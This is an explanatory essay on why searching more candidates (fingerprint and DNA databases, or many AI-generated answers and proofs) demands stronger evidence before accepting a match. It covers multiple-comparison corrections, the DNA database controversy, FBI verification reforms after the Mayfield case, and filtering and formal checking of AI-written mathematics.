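The direct evidence that a wider search makes wrong answers more convincing to people is weak because researchers have hardly tested the claim. None of these experiments both varied n and measured how often people accepted wrong answers. Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance, but they trained the model instead of varying n, and the faults in their reading task probably exaggerated the effect.

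Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could have a model write many answers to questions with known solutions, discard the correct ones, and show people either a random wrong answer or the highest-scoring of 16 wrong answers. If people accepted 41 per cent of the random ones, as in the reading task before training, the bell-curve model predicts that they would accept about 59 per cent of the highest-scoring ones with ρ at 0.25 and 48 per cent with ρ at 0.1. About 120 judgements of each kind of answer would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the larger rise, and about 800 of each would give the same chance of detecting the smaller one.

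## How much more evidence a wider search requires

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to work out how much stronger a match must be after a wide search. It divides the acceptable risk of a false match among the comparisons. If a laboratory wants the chance of any false match in N comparisons to be at most α, it can allow each comparison a chance of at most α/N.

Suppose the laboratory accepts a 1 per cent risk of a false match. If it compares a latent print with one suspect's, it can use a test that a wrong person would pass one time in 100. If it searches 47 million records, it needs a test that a wrong person would pass only one time in 4.7 billion.

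This rule is safe no matter how the comparisons depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But it is too strict when the comparisons are strongly correlated, as Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) note in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*. For example, if a database stores each print several times, the laboratory can divide the risk by the number of different prints instead.

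### One bit for each doubling

Measuring evidence in bits makes it easier to compare searches of different sizes. One bit doubles the odds that two prints have the same source. Agreement on a detail provides one bit if the true source's print always matches the latent print on that detail and half of all other prints do too. Bits from independent details add up, so agreement on ten such details multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

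Dividing the permitted error by N therefore requires log₂ N more bits of evidence, which is 25.5 bits for 47 million records. Doubling a search requires one more bit, and a tenfold increase requires 3.3. By this measure, a match needed only 1.1 more bits after the FBI's database grew from 58 million people to 128 million, and choosing the best of 64 generated answers requires six more.

The evidence required grows slowly as a search widens, but a smudged latent print may not contain many bits. In the Mayfield case, the types of the seven minutiae that the examiner first marked would have supplied at most seven bits, and only if he had not revised his readings. The details must also be independent, so a second program that counts the same minutiae as the first adds almost no evidence.

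### False discoveries and bumps in particle physics

Some searches are meant to produce many findings, and the people who run them can tolerate a few false ones. Geneticists, for example, may test millions of genetic variants for a link with a disease. If they insisted on no false findings, they would miss most of the real links. Instead, they often control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of findings that are false.

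The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. The researcher sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/N, and accepts the first k results. With a million tests and α at 5 per cent, a single finding needs a p-value of one in 20 million or less. If there are 1,000 findings, the weakest needs only one in 20,000, which is about ten bits less evidence. The requirement is lower only because there are many findings, so when police search for one culprit, k is 1 and the limit is α/N again.

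Particle physicists cannot easily say what N is. A new particle shows up as a bump in a graph, an excess of events at a certain mass. If no theory predicts the mass, physicists must search the whole graph, and chance alone can produce a bump somewhere, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, measure it by a trial factor, which compares the probability of such an excess anywhere in the range with its probability at one fixed mass.

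When the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson in 2012, the probability of a bump that large arising by chance at that mass was 1.7 in a billion. The probability of one arising anywhere in the range searched was 1.7 in ten million. The trial factor was therefore about 100, or 6.6 bits.

The trial factor depends on roughly how many bump widths fit into the range searched, rather than simply on the number of points on the graph. This is because the detector blurs each particle's mass, so tests at neighbouring masses give nearly the same result. The factor also grows with the height of the bump, because a higher bump fixes the mass more precisely, leaving more distinct places where it could have been. In an example by Gross and Vitells, the range was equivalent to about 5.6 independent regions. By their formula, the trial factor would be about 22 for a bump three standard deviations high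 and about 36 for a bump five standard deviations high.

Physicists also disagree about how much of their field to count as "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues recount that in 1968 the physicist Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance would produce several bumps of four standard deviations every year, but a bump of five standard deviations only about once in 35 years. This estimate is one origin of the rule that a discovery needs five standard deviations.

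People judging graphs by eye were already poor at allowing for the breadth of a search. Another physicist, Lynch, wrote a program that hid an experimenter's graph among a hundred simulated ones with no real bump in them. The first person to use it picked two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one.

Fingerprint searches raise the same question of what to count. The FBI examiner in the Mayfield case searched three databases for at least eight prints from the investigation. If a false match on any of the eight could have led to an arrest, the investigation needed three more bits of evidence than a search for one print. Some comparisons are easy to overlook. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) shows that an examiner who matches a cut wire to a tool has to make many separate comparisons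 to reach one conclusion. Iris software that tries seven rotations of each code also makes several comparisons per code, which raises the evidence required by up to 2.8 bits.

### The dispute over DNA databases

All these methods require a stronger match after a wider search. But when police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, most statisticians who have studied the question say the search does not weaken the match.

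A DNA laboratory measures a person's DNA at a set of places called markers. The match probability, p, is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same results. The US National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) advised multiplying p by the number of people in the database searched. It compared a search to tossing 20 coins repeatedly. If all 20 land heads on the only attempt, the coins are probably biased, but one such result in a million attempts is unsurprising.

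In 1999 the Danish statistician Anders Stockmarr defended the same correction with a different argument, summarised in *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006). Before the search, nobody had reason to ask whether the person who matched was the source. Stockmarr therefore tested whether the source was somewhere in the database, a hypothesis that did not depend on the result. The strength of evidence for a hypothesis is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For Stockmarr's hypothesis, a single match in a database of N people has a likelihood ratio of 1/(Np).

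Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, had already rejected the correction. A court has to decide about one person, not about the database as a whole. The evidence against that person is that their profile matches and that everyone else's in the database does not. Since the search has ruled out the others, each remaining person is slightly more likely to be the source. If T people could have left the DNA, all equally likely at the start, and N of them are in the database, the likelihood ratio for the matched person is

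(1/p) × (1 + (N − 1)/(T − N)).

This is never less than 1/p, the value for a suspect who was the only person tested.

They support this with an extreme case. If a database held everyone on earth and exactly one person matched, that person would certainly be the source, but the correction would make the match worthless. They also point out that the order of testing should not matter. Suppose that police test a suspect and find a match. Under the correction, a defence lawyer could then ask for a database search and, if it found no one else, argue that the case had become weaker.

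Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, replace the council's coin comparison with a better one. Someone drops a biased coin into a piggy bank. A tester takes out a handful of coins and tosses each 20 times. One lands heads every time, and the others land heads about half the time. The other coins' ordinary results do not make this coin less likely to be the biased one. Donnelly and Friedman also note that 1/(Np) falls below 1 when N is greater than 1/p, so the only person in the database who matched could cite the match as evidence of innocence.

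### The Puckett case

Diana Sylvester, a nurse in San Francisco, was killed in 1972. In 2004 a search of California's DNA database led police to John Puckett, who had earlier convictions for rape. The sample had deteriorated so badly that only five and a half of the usual 13 markers were usable, and an analyst added two and a half more from faint results. *DNA matches aren't always a lock* (Felch and Dolan, 2008) reports that there was no other physical evidence against Puckett and that the prosecutor told the jury the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 1.1 million. *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* (Clarke) gives the size of the database as 338,000 people. The judge did not let the jury hear the council's correction, and the jury convicted Puckett.

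Multiplying the match probability by the size of the database gives 338,000/1,100,000, or 0.31, which newspapers reported as "one in three". Strictly, 0.31 is the number of coincidental matches to expect if the source is not in the database. The chance of at least one such match is about 26 per cent, and 31 per cent is an upper limit on that chance.

The probability that the matched person is the source also depends on how many people could have left the DNA. Suppose 10 million people could have, all equally likely, including the 338,000 in the database. The source would then be in the database in about 34 of every 1,000 searches. The next table shows how 1,000 searches would end.

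| Result of the search | Number of searches |
|---|---|
| No match | 711 |
| One match, to the wrong person | 218 |
| One match, to the source | 25 |
| More than one match | 46 |

About 10.2 per cent of searches that end with a single match have found the source. If police had picked one of the 10 million people at random, tested nobody else and found a match, the probability that this person was the source would be 9.9 per cent. Searching the database makes right and wrong matches far more common, but it hardly changes the ratio between them. Repeated attempts by a language model at one problem have the same effect on the right and wrong answers that pass.

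The 26 per cent is the chance that a search would turn up at least one innocent person if the source were not in the database, which matters to someone deciding whether to run such searches. A jury is concerned with the chance that this match is right, which is 10.2 per cent. Clarke calls the corrected figure a "one in three chance of an erroneous match", which suggests that the match had a two in three chance of being right, but with 10 million equally likely sources it would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

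The jury's figure, a match probability of 1 in 1.1 million, was just as easy to misread. At that rate, about nine other people among the 10 million would match by coincidence, so the figure is not the probability that someone else left the DNA.

The 10.2 per cent figure ignores all the other evidence, so it is not an estimate of the probability that Puckett was guilty. Puckett had been in the area at the time and had committed similar crimes, both of which raise the probability. The judge kept the jury from hearing the evidence about an earlier suspect, who had since died. To raise the probability from 10.2 per cent to 99 per cent, the rest of the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 870, which takes 9.8 bits.

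### Where the cost of breadth goes

The two sides' likelihood ratios differ because they apply to different hypotheses, which had different odds before the search. In this example, Stockmarr's ratio is 3.3 and applies to the hypothesis that the source was somewhere in the database, which had starting odds of about 1 to 29. Balding and Donnelly's ratio is 1.14 million and applies to the hypothesis that the source was Puckett in particular, which had starting odds of 1 to 10 million. Multiplying each ratio by its starting odds gives the same result, odds of about 1 to 9, or a probability of 10.2 per cent. Donnelly and Friedman concede that the two effects tend to balance, but object that the council gave "the right answer to the wrong question".

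Storvik and Egeland started from the other side's position and reached the same figure. They asked how often the accusation is wrong when a search has produced exactly one match, rather than how often searches of this kind lead to a wrong accusation. In the Puckett example, that error rate is 89.8 per cent, which is 100 per cent minus the 10.2 per cent.

So Balding and Donnelly still account for the breadth of a search, but they do it in the starting odds. Reaching even odds on one person out of 10 million takes 23.3 bits of evidence, and Puckett's profile supplied 20.1, about three too few. The number of bits required is the same whether or not police search a database. In an ordinary investigation, however, detectives have a reason to suspect someone before testing their DNA, and that reason supplies some of the bits. After a search with no other leads, the match has to supply nearly all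 of them.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues that Balding and Stockmarr are each right under different conditions. When the expected number of false matches is far below one, as with a good DNA profile, the match outweighs the poor starting odds and Balding is right. When it is far above one, as when a government screens a population for suspicious behaviour, the starting odds outweigh the match and Stockmarr's caution applies. Telling which condition holds depends on counting the right group. In the Puckett case, the expected number of false matches was only 0.31 in the database but about nine among everyone who could have been the source.

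More complete profiles can easily supply enough bits to make up for the size of the database. The next table subtracts the bits required by the database's size from the bits the profile supplies. The remaining bits protect against a coincidental match anywhere in the database.

| Search | Bits in the profile | Bits for the database | Bits remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puckett, partial profile | 20.1 | 18.4 | 1.7 |
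| Raymond Easton, six markers | 25.1 | 19.3 | 5.8 |
| Full 13 markers, 100 million people | 49.8 | 26.6 | 23.3 |

The DNA profile of Easton, a British man, matched DNA from a robbery he did not commit. By Clarke's figures, the match probability was 1 in 37 million, and the expected number of coincidental matches in the database was 1/57. On average, 57 such searches would produce about one false match. The last row comes from *Developing criteria and data to determine best options*, which puts the chance of a coincidental match between unrelated people at 1 in 10 million for a full profile and a database of 100 million.

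Many databases nevertheless use a fixed standard for a match, regardless of how many people's profiles they hold. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* reports that Interpol's database and the European Union's exchange system both require at least six fully matching markers to return a match. As countries add profiles, such a rule gives less protection against false matches.

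American courts have mostly let juries hear the uncorrected match probability. In *People v. Nelson* (2008), police had investigated a 1976 murder by searching a database of about 184,000 people. The California Supreme Court held that the rarity of a profile is relevant however police found the suspect. Kaye (2008), in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, agrees with the outcome of such cases but criticises the courts for avoiding the statistical dispute.

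### Errors that a search selects

Balding and Donnelly's argument works well for DNA because each wrong person has the same chance, p, of matching. A wrong person who matches on eight markers looks no more like the source if they come from a large database than from a small one. Balding and Donnelly also set aside laboratory errors, as do Donnelly and Friedman. Storvik and Egeland assume that nobody misreads a profile.

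These assumptions fail when a person compares the candidates. The examiner sees only the few prints, out of 47 million, that the search found most similar to the latent print, and those are the ones the examiner is most likely to get wrong. The examiner's false acceptance rate therefore depends on how the search chose the candidates, and it can rise with N.

Suppose that the highest-ranked candidate is the true source in 300 of every 1,000 searches, and that the examiner accepts 270 of those. If the examiner also accepted 0.13 per cent of the 700 wrong candidates, the rate for randomly chosen prints in the earlier bell-curve example, there would be about one false identification. But in that example the rate rose to 40 per cent for the best wrong print among 47 million when the shared error, ρ, was 0.5. At that rate there would be about 280 false identifications, more than the number of correct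 ones. The search ranks the true source first equally often in both cases, but an identification by the examiner multiplies the odds that the candidate is the true source by about 670 at the lower error rate and by only 2.3 at the higher one.

Even searching a fingerprint database that held everyone on earth would not identify the source with certainty. The database would contain the source, but someone else's similar print might rank higher. Other people in the database would also remain possible sources, because the examiner would have looked at only a few of their prints, and the low scores the program gave the rest would not rule them out.

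Balding and Donnelly's argument works if p is instead the rate at which examiners accept wrong candidates from a search of the same kind and size. The FBI tests come close to measuring that rate, because they used pairs from real searches. If examiners accept 90 per cent of true matches and 0.2 per cent of wrong candidates, an identification multiplies the odds by 450, which is strong evidence. For pairs as misleading as the two in the Chinese test, which examiners falsely identified 22 per cent of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by about four. Researchers would have to measure the rate again whenever the database or the matching program changed much, whereas a geneticist can calculate p for a DNA profile without knowing the size of the database.

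### How far the human threshold must rise

In the bell-curve example, the verifier's threshold was 3 standard deviations, which a random wrong candidate passes 0.13 per cent of the time. With ρ at 0.5, the best wrong candidate among 47 million makes an impression of 2.79 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. To keep the false acceptance rate at 0.13 per cent, the verifier would have to raise the threshold from 3 to about 5.4, which is three of these smaller standard deviations above 2.79.

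The next table gives the threshold for other values of ρ. The last column gives the rise in bits, calculated by comparing how often a random wrong candidate would pass the old threshold and the new one.

| Shared error (ρ) | Threshold needed | A random wrong candidate would pass | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 time in 740 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.30 | 1 in 120,000 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.41 | 1 in 32 million | 15.4 |
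| 1 | 6.55 | 1 in 35 billion | 25.5 |

If the verifier judges exactly as the program does, the verifier's threshold must rise by the full log₂ N bits, as if there had been no search score and the verifier had compared every print in person. If their errors are unrelated, the threshold can stay the same. The size of the search therefore sets the maximum extra evidence a verifier may need, and the amount needed within that limit depends on how much the verifier and the program share errors.

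The adjustment is modest for small searches. If ρ is 0.5, a person who checks the best of 100 generated answers would need a threshold of about 3.9. But a chatbot user who doesn't know how many answers the system generated can't tell whether they need to adjust the threshold at all.

A higher threshold also rejects more right candidates. Suppose that a right candidate makes an impression of 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A verifier would accept 99.9 per cent of right candidates with a threshold of 3, but only 73 per cent with a threshold of 5.4. Many latent prints may contain too little detail for even the true source to make an impression that strong, and a laboratory that followed the rule would have to report those searches as inconclusive.

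Such a threshold also probably couldn't be set accurately. Examiners would have to make hundreds of millions of comparisons to confirm that random wrong prints pass only once in 32 million times. The figure also depends on the bell curve holding far beyond the range where anyone has checked it, and on ρ staying the same for the closest near misses. Physicists avoid a similar difficulty by running their whole search many times on simulated data that contain no new particle, and recording how large the biggest bump tends to be. A fingerprint laboratory could likewise run searches on prints whose sources it knows are not in the database, and count how often its examiners identify someone.

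Lowering ρ can do more than raising the threshold. In the example, a verifier who switched from a check with ρ = 0.5 to an equally accurate one with ρ = 0 could return to a threshold of 3 and keep nearly all the right candidates. Easton's whereabouts provided such a check, because the database search had selected him for his DNA markers, not for where he was on the day of the robbery. He lived 170 miles away and had a solid alibi. Tests on further markers, which the search had not used, then cleared him.

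## Checking procedures for wide searches

Raymond Easton's alibi was a good check on a DNA match because the database search had not used it. Fingerprint examiners and mathematicians often have no evidence from outside the search, and must judge the same print or proof that the search selected. Laboratories and developers can still change how independently verifiers judge a candidate, what they see while judging it, how many candidates they receive and what kind of proof they demand.

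The FBI tried several of these changes after the Mayfield case. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, a chapter of the Justice Department inspector general's 2006 report, contains 18 recommendations. The same office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), describes which ones the laboratory adopted.

### Recording the evidence before seeing a candidate

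The examiner who misidentified Mayfield changed five of his seven readings of the latent print after seeing Mayfield's print. Under the new rules, examiners must finish analysing a latent print, mark its details on a photograph and note any signs of distortion before they look at an exemplar. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph and leave the first unchanged. A reviewer can then tell which details the examiner found in the latent print alone and which they found only after seeing the exemplar.

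The inspector general had proposed a less laborious version for database searches, because most of them end without an identification. Examiners would first look quickly through the candidates. If one seemed promising, they would put that person's print aside and complete the written analysis before going further. The FBI made no such exception. Its stricter rule is probably better for a wide search, because an examiner who has just seen a very close candidate can't forget it.

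The new rules still allow examiners to change their minds. The inspector general wanted them to give less weight to details they noticed only after seeing the exemplar. FBI procedures don't require this, although the training materials say that such re-analysis "should be treated with caution". A complete ban on re-analysis would prevent examiners from correcting the real mistakes that a second look sometimes reveals.

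The inspector general cites no experiment that measured whether recording the analysis first reduces errors. The main argument for doing so is a logical one, that agreement counts as evidence only if the examiner's reading could have differed.

### Verifying without knowing the first answer

In an ordinary FBI verification, the second examiner knows that a colleague has already identified someone, but a blind verifier doesn't. The FBI now requires both kinds of check when an identification rests on a single latent print, as it did in the Mayfield case. A supervisor chooses the blind verifier from a different team and provides unmarked photographs instead of images from the IAFIS screen, which would reveal that the computer had proposed the candidate. The laboratory also sends out single exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification, so that receiving a case doesn't reveal the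 first examiner's answer. Examiners told the inspector general that they couldn't guess that answer.

The best evidence for blind verification comes from the FBI's 2011 test, in which examiners made six false identifications and no two examiners made the same one. A blind second opinion would therefore have caught all six.

Blind verification would catch fewer errors on pairs that many examiners find misleading. In the earlier invented case, one search in 200 turns up a near miss that 22 per cent of examiners would accept. If examiners make no other false identifications, one examiner accepts 0.11 per cent of wrong candidates. Two examiners working blind would both accept only about one wrong candidate in 800,000 if their errors were unrelated, but they would actually accept about one in 4,100, because the same near misses mislead both. The blind verifier would still catch 78 per cent of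 the first examiner's false identifications. Blindness only removes the influence of a colleague's opinion, though, and does not make the two prints look less alike.

The laboratory also rechecked 174 old identifications, each based on a single print searched in IAFIS, and blind verification confirmed all of them. This is reassuring, but finding no errors in 174 cases is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7 per cent, and a near miss that misled the first examiner could also have misled the second.

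Disagreements between examiners became more common. In the original investigation, examiners had described refused verifications as extremely rare. By 2011, every examiner the inspector general interviewed had been involved in at least a few. The FBI did not adopt a recommendation to have new examiners start again after each disagreement. The two who disagree must still try to resolve it themselves, so one may persuade the other. However, the case file must now record the dispute, and any resulting identification needs blind verification.

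### Hiding the ranking

In the casework experiment that moved matching prints up and down AFIS lists, false identifications were more common at the top of the list. This suggests that a laboratory could avoid some of them by shuffling the candidates. Hiding only the scores would probably do little, since they had no effect on decisions in that experiment. The FBI hides both rank and score from blind verifiers by giving them photographs, but the first examiner still works from the ranked list.

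Shuffling the list would slow examiners down, unless they had to compare every entry anyway. Most true matches appear at the top of the list, so an examiner who starts there usually needs only one comparison to reach the match. On a shuffled list of 20, reaching the match would take 10.5 comparisons on average.

Shuffling the list prevents examiners from trusting a candidate because of its rank, but the list still contains the same prints, so a real resemblance can still mislead them. In the face recognition experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers had more trouble with the wrong pairs that the programs rated most similar, even though they never saw the programs' verdicts.

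### Adding known non-matches

A laboratory can also mix in decoys, which are pairs of prints that it knows come from different people. A team reviewing the FBI's procedures after the Mayfield error proposed that up to 10 per cent of blind verifications consist of challenging non-matches. The inspector general wanted to spread decoys through all verifications instead, so that a verifier could never assume a colleague had already made an identification. The first examiner would have no part in choosing the decoys.

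The FBI did not adopt decoys. A unit chief worked with several examiners to create realistic ones, but told the inspector general that this was difficult and time-consuming. One of the inspector general's consultants had foreseen this problem because non-matches that are hard to exclude seldom turn up in casework. Large databases should make such non-matches easier to find. A laboratory could search a database with a latent print whose source it knows, remove that person from the results and keep the closest remaining candidate as a decoy. The FBI's tests of examiners used non-matching pairs from searches in much the same way.

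The evidence that decoys would reduce errors is indirect. Examiners who expected near misses did well in the experiment by Eldridge and colleagues. People who see fewer matches are less likely to accept a non-match, but they also overlook more true matches, and decoys would probably have both effects. Easy decoys might do harm, because verifiers could learn that a superficial comparison is enough to spot them.

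Decoys would also let the laboratory measure how often verifiers go wrong, since it knows the correct answers. If verifiers rejected 300 decoys in a row, the laboratory could be 95 per cent confident that their false acceptance rate for such pairs was below 1 per cent. Showing that it was below 0.2 per cent would take about 1,500 decoys. If decoys made up a tenth of all verifications, that would require 15,000 verifications, whereas the FBI had made only about 1,200 identifications from IAFIS searches by 2006. One laboratory could therefore use decoys to detect a high error rate, but measuring a low one would take many years or the help of other laboratories.

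### Stricter explanations but no objective threshold

The inspector general supported research into an objective threshold for declaring an identification, because an examiner's gut reaction might hide important differences. By 2011 the FBI laboratory had software that rated the quality of a latent print, but it was still validating the software and had no guidelines for using it. It had not begun the research into how much agreement is enough. It had also abolished its rule that a supervisor must approve identifications based on fewer than 12 minutiae. The inspector general closed the recommendation anyway because the FBI had committed to the research. Examiners still used trained judgement to decide whether two prints agreed sufficiently, and the new procedures did not require more agreement as the database grew.

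The FBI tightened its rules on explaining away differences. An examiner who attributes a difference to distortion must now have physical evidence of the distortion and be as confident in that explanation as in the identification. The stricter rules matter most when an identification needs several explanations. In the earlier example with five independent explanations, raising the confidence in each from 80 to 99 per cent would raise the chance that all five are right from 33 to 95 per cent.

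Examiners may use pores and the shapes of ridge edges only where the latent print is reliable and the finger pressed about as hard as it did for the exemplar. An FBI study found that these features can look different even in prints taken from the same finger on the same day.

Another recommendation would have let examiners answer "inconclusive" when they saw strong agreement but couldn't be sure of their explanation for a difference. The laboratory refused, partly because a "maybe" could lead to a wrongful arrest or conviction. Its examiners must instead declare that the latent print has no value for identification. This rule protects the person on the candidate list, but if the true source turns up later, the laboratory has to reverse that decision before it can identify the source.

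### Filtering answers before people review them

Each of these FBI procedures adds work for people, which is a problem when a computer can produce candidates faster than anyone can check them. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark every step of 200 AI-written solutions to recent competition problems. The marking and several rounds of review took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution.

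A program could reject some of the bad solutions first. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for how many solutions experts must then review for each valid one that reaches them:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

Here p is the share of solutions that are valid before any filtering. The true negative rate, TNR, is the share of invalid solutions that the filter rejects, so 1 − TNR is its false acceptance rate. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of valid solutions that it rejects. The 1 at the start is the valid solution, and the rest of the formula is the number of invalid ones that pass the filter with it.

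One common filter is voting. A language model judges the whole solution several times, and the program rejects the solution if enough of the verdicts are negative. Extra votes soon stop helping. In one test by Nie and colleagues, the filter rejected 35.6 per cent of invalid research proofs with 16 votes and the same share with 64. More votes give a better estimate of the model's typical verdict, but a model that tends to overlook a mistake will usually overlook it again.

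OSVerify separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it is real. The idea is that checking a specific suspected error is easier than searching a long argument for anything that might be wrong. A language model looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, and describes each one it suspects. The same model then receives the problem, the full solution and one suspected error, and judges 16 times whether that error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The program rejects the solution if any suspected error receives enough "serious" votes.

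The researchers tested this on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to 20 research-level mathematics problems. They used a fairly weak model to simulate the case where the problems are too hard for the checker. The table shows the results when each filter was allowed to reject at most 5 per cent of valid solutions. The last two columns apply the formula, assuming that 1 per cent of the search's solutions are valid and that each review takes two and a half hours.

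| Filter | Invalid solutions rejected | Reviews per valid solution | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 250 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 68 | 170 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 45 | 112 |
| OSVerify, with extra training for the second stage | 62.3% | 40 | 101 |

These savings are probably somewhat optimistic. The test set had only 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions, so a limit of 5 per cent allowed each filter to reject just one valid solution. The researchers also chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions they measured performance on. In a fairer check, they set the threshold on 100 valid solutions to other problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, and applied it to new ones. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions at that setting.

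OSVerify also searches widely, but for errors. Each suspected error in a valid solution is another chance for the second stage to confirm a mistake that isn't there. If it wrongly confirms 1 per cent of these suspicions, and they are independent, a valid solution with five of them has about a 5 per cent chance of being rejected. A program that searches harder for errors therefore needs a stricter second stage.

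A filter of this strength cannot compensate for a search that becomes much less selective. If only one solution in 1,000 were valid, experts using OSVerify would have to review about 440 solutions for each valid one. To bring that number back to 45, the filter would have to reject 95.8 per cent of invalid solutions instead of 58 per cent.

### The errors that get past a filter

Filtering also selects, because the invalid solutions that reach people are those in which the program could not find a fatal error. On FirstProof-Eval, letting OSVerify reject up to 10 per cent of valid solutions instead of 5 per cent raised its rejection rate for invalid ones only from 58.0 to 60.8 per cent. Most of the invalid solutions that still passed were apparently not borderline cases. The system either never flagged their real errors or did not rate them as serious.

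Suppose a search produces 100 valid solutions and 9,900 invalid ones, and experts reviewing them all would accept 5 per cent of the invalid ones, or 495. OSVerify would filter out all but 4,158 of the invalid solutions. If it removed misleading and obvious mistakes equally often, experts would accept about 208 of those left. But if experts and OSVerify miss the same mistakes, all 495 might remain, and the experts' false acceptance rate would rise from 5 to 12 per cent.

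Even then, the filter would not have added any false positives. It could add them only if people trusted it and checked less carefully, or if developers used the saved time to search more widely. In the worst case above, a developer who kept the experts just as busy could generate 2.35 times as many solutions. The experts would see about 223 valid solutions instead of 100, but would also accept about 1,160 invalid ones instead of 495.

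The formula gives the number of solutions experts review but doesn't account for their mistakes, which are not negligible. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 200 solutions from *Hard2Verify* and found, with confirmation from a human expert, that 5 of the 42 solutions the original markers had passed were invalid. Four contained a false step, and one left out half of the required proof. The markers made these errors even though they worked from official solutions and reviewers checked their work in several rounds. They accepted only about 3 per cent of the invalid solutions, but because valid solutions were scarce, 12 per cent of the solutions they passed were invalid.

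### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes require a proof that a computer can check, such as one written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. However many wrong proofs a search generates, the most convincing one is therefore no more likely to pass than the others.

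Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that experienced mathematicians form an impression of an argument, its "smell", well before they have checked each step. Papers in some fields run to more than a hundred pages, so referees often rely heavily on that impression. This worked reasonably well for human authors, because those with poor intuition usually made visible mistakes elsewhere too. Language models learn to write text that resembles good proofs, so they can produce a polished argument around an elementary error. The model's training and the reader's first impression have a high shared error because both favor text that looks like a good proof, even when it is wrong.

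Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. People must still check that the statement matches what they meant. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. This version assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. A program that let them start at 0 could "disprove" the theorem with 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. People must also check the definitions that a statement relies on. Klowden and Tao note that someone could in theory tamper with the definitions in a shared library of formal mathematics.

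This gap matters more in a wide search if the AI writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 proves the intended theorem, while one in 100 proves an easy but wrongly stated version. Only about one in 11 passing proofs will then prove the intended theorem, however long the search runs. A person can prevent this by writing and checking the formal statement before the search begins, and that one check covers every attempt. The FBI's rule about recording the latent print first is similar, because it also makes people decide what an answer must match before they see an attractive one.

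Formal proof has quickly become less work for people. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that putting a proof into formal language usually took five to ten times as long as writing it. By the end of September, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg wrote in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that AI was good at doing this automatically, which leaves people with the much shorter job of checking the translation. Fingerprint matches and advice can't be checked this way, because nobody can state in formal language what would make them right.

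A formal proof may also teach the reader very little. Goldberg compares it to directions that describe every footstep and pebble, which get someone to the destination without teaching them the route.

### Adapting to AI-written mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions to 372 major mathematical problems. Goldberg expected the results to be true, because people could check the Lean versions, but thought it was not yet clear whether the manuscripts contained proofs people could learn from. Marking 372 manuscripts carefully would take more than 900 hours at the rate for competition solutions, and research papers take much longer to mark.

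Some results hardly need these procedures. The Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials that had been open since 1884, was disproved in July 2026 by a counterexample a few lines long, which anyone with the right training can verify directly. Other results depend on long written arguments, which can contain mistakes even when their conclusions are true. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints and found mathematical mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after the corrections.

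Goldberg argues that journals are at breaking point and shouldn't consider papers to which AI made major contributions. Such proofs would instead go into a special section of a preprint server, each with a Lean certificate and room for people to add explanations. Goldberg admits that this would tempt authors to hide their use of AI. Goldberg also suggests that universities limit how many papers they consider from each job applicant.

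A conference or journal could likewise limit how many papers each author may submit, say to five. It could also publish the submissions with their authors' names and ask an author of each paper to explain the work. The total number of submissions might still grow, because more authors could submit papers.

Such a limit would also move part of the selection from referees to authors. Someone who generated 50 papers and submitted the five that looked most impressive would have run the same kind of search as before, and referees would still receive papers selected for looking impressive. The limit would help more if it led authors to check their five papers properly. Publishing the names and asking for an explanation would give them some incentive to do that.

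### What each procedure costs

Recording every analysis takes time. The inspector general warned in 2006 that the FBI could not do it without many more staff or fewer cases, and the laboratory's reviewers suggested accepting fewer cases from state and local police. More careful checking may therefore harm people whose cases the laboratory never examines.

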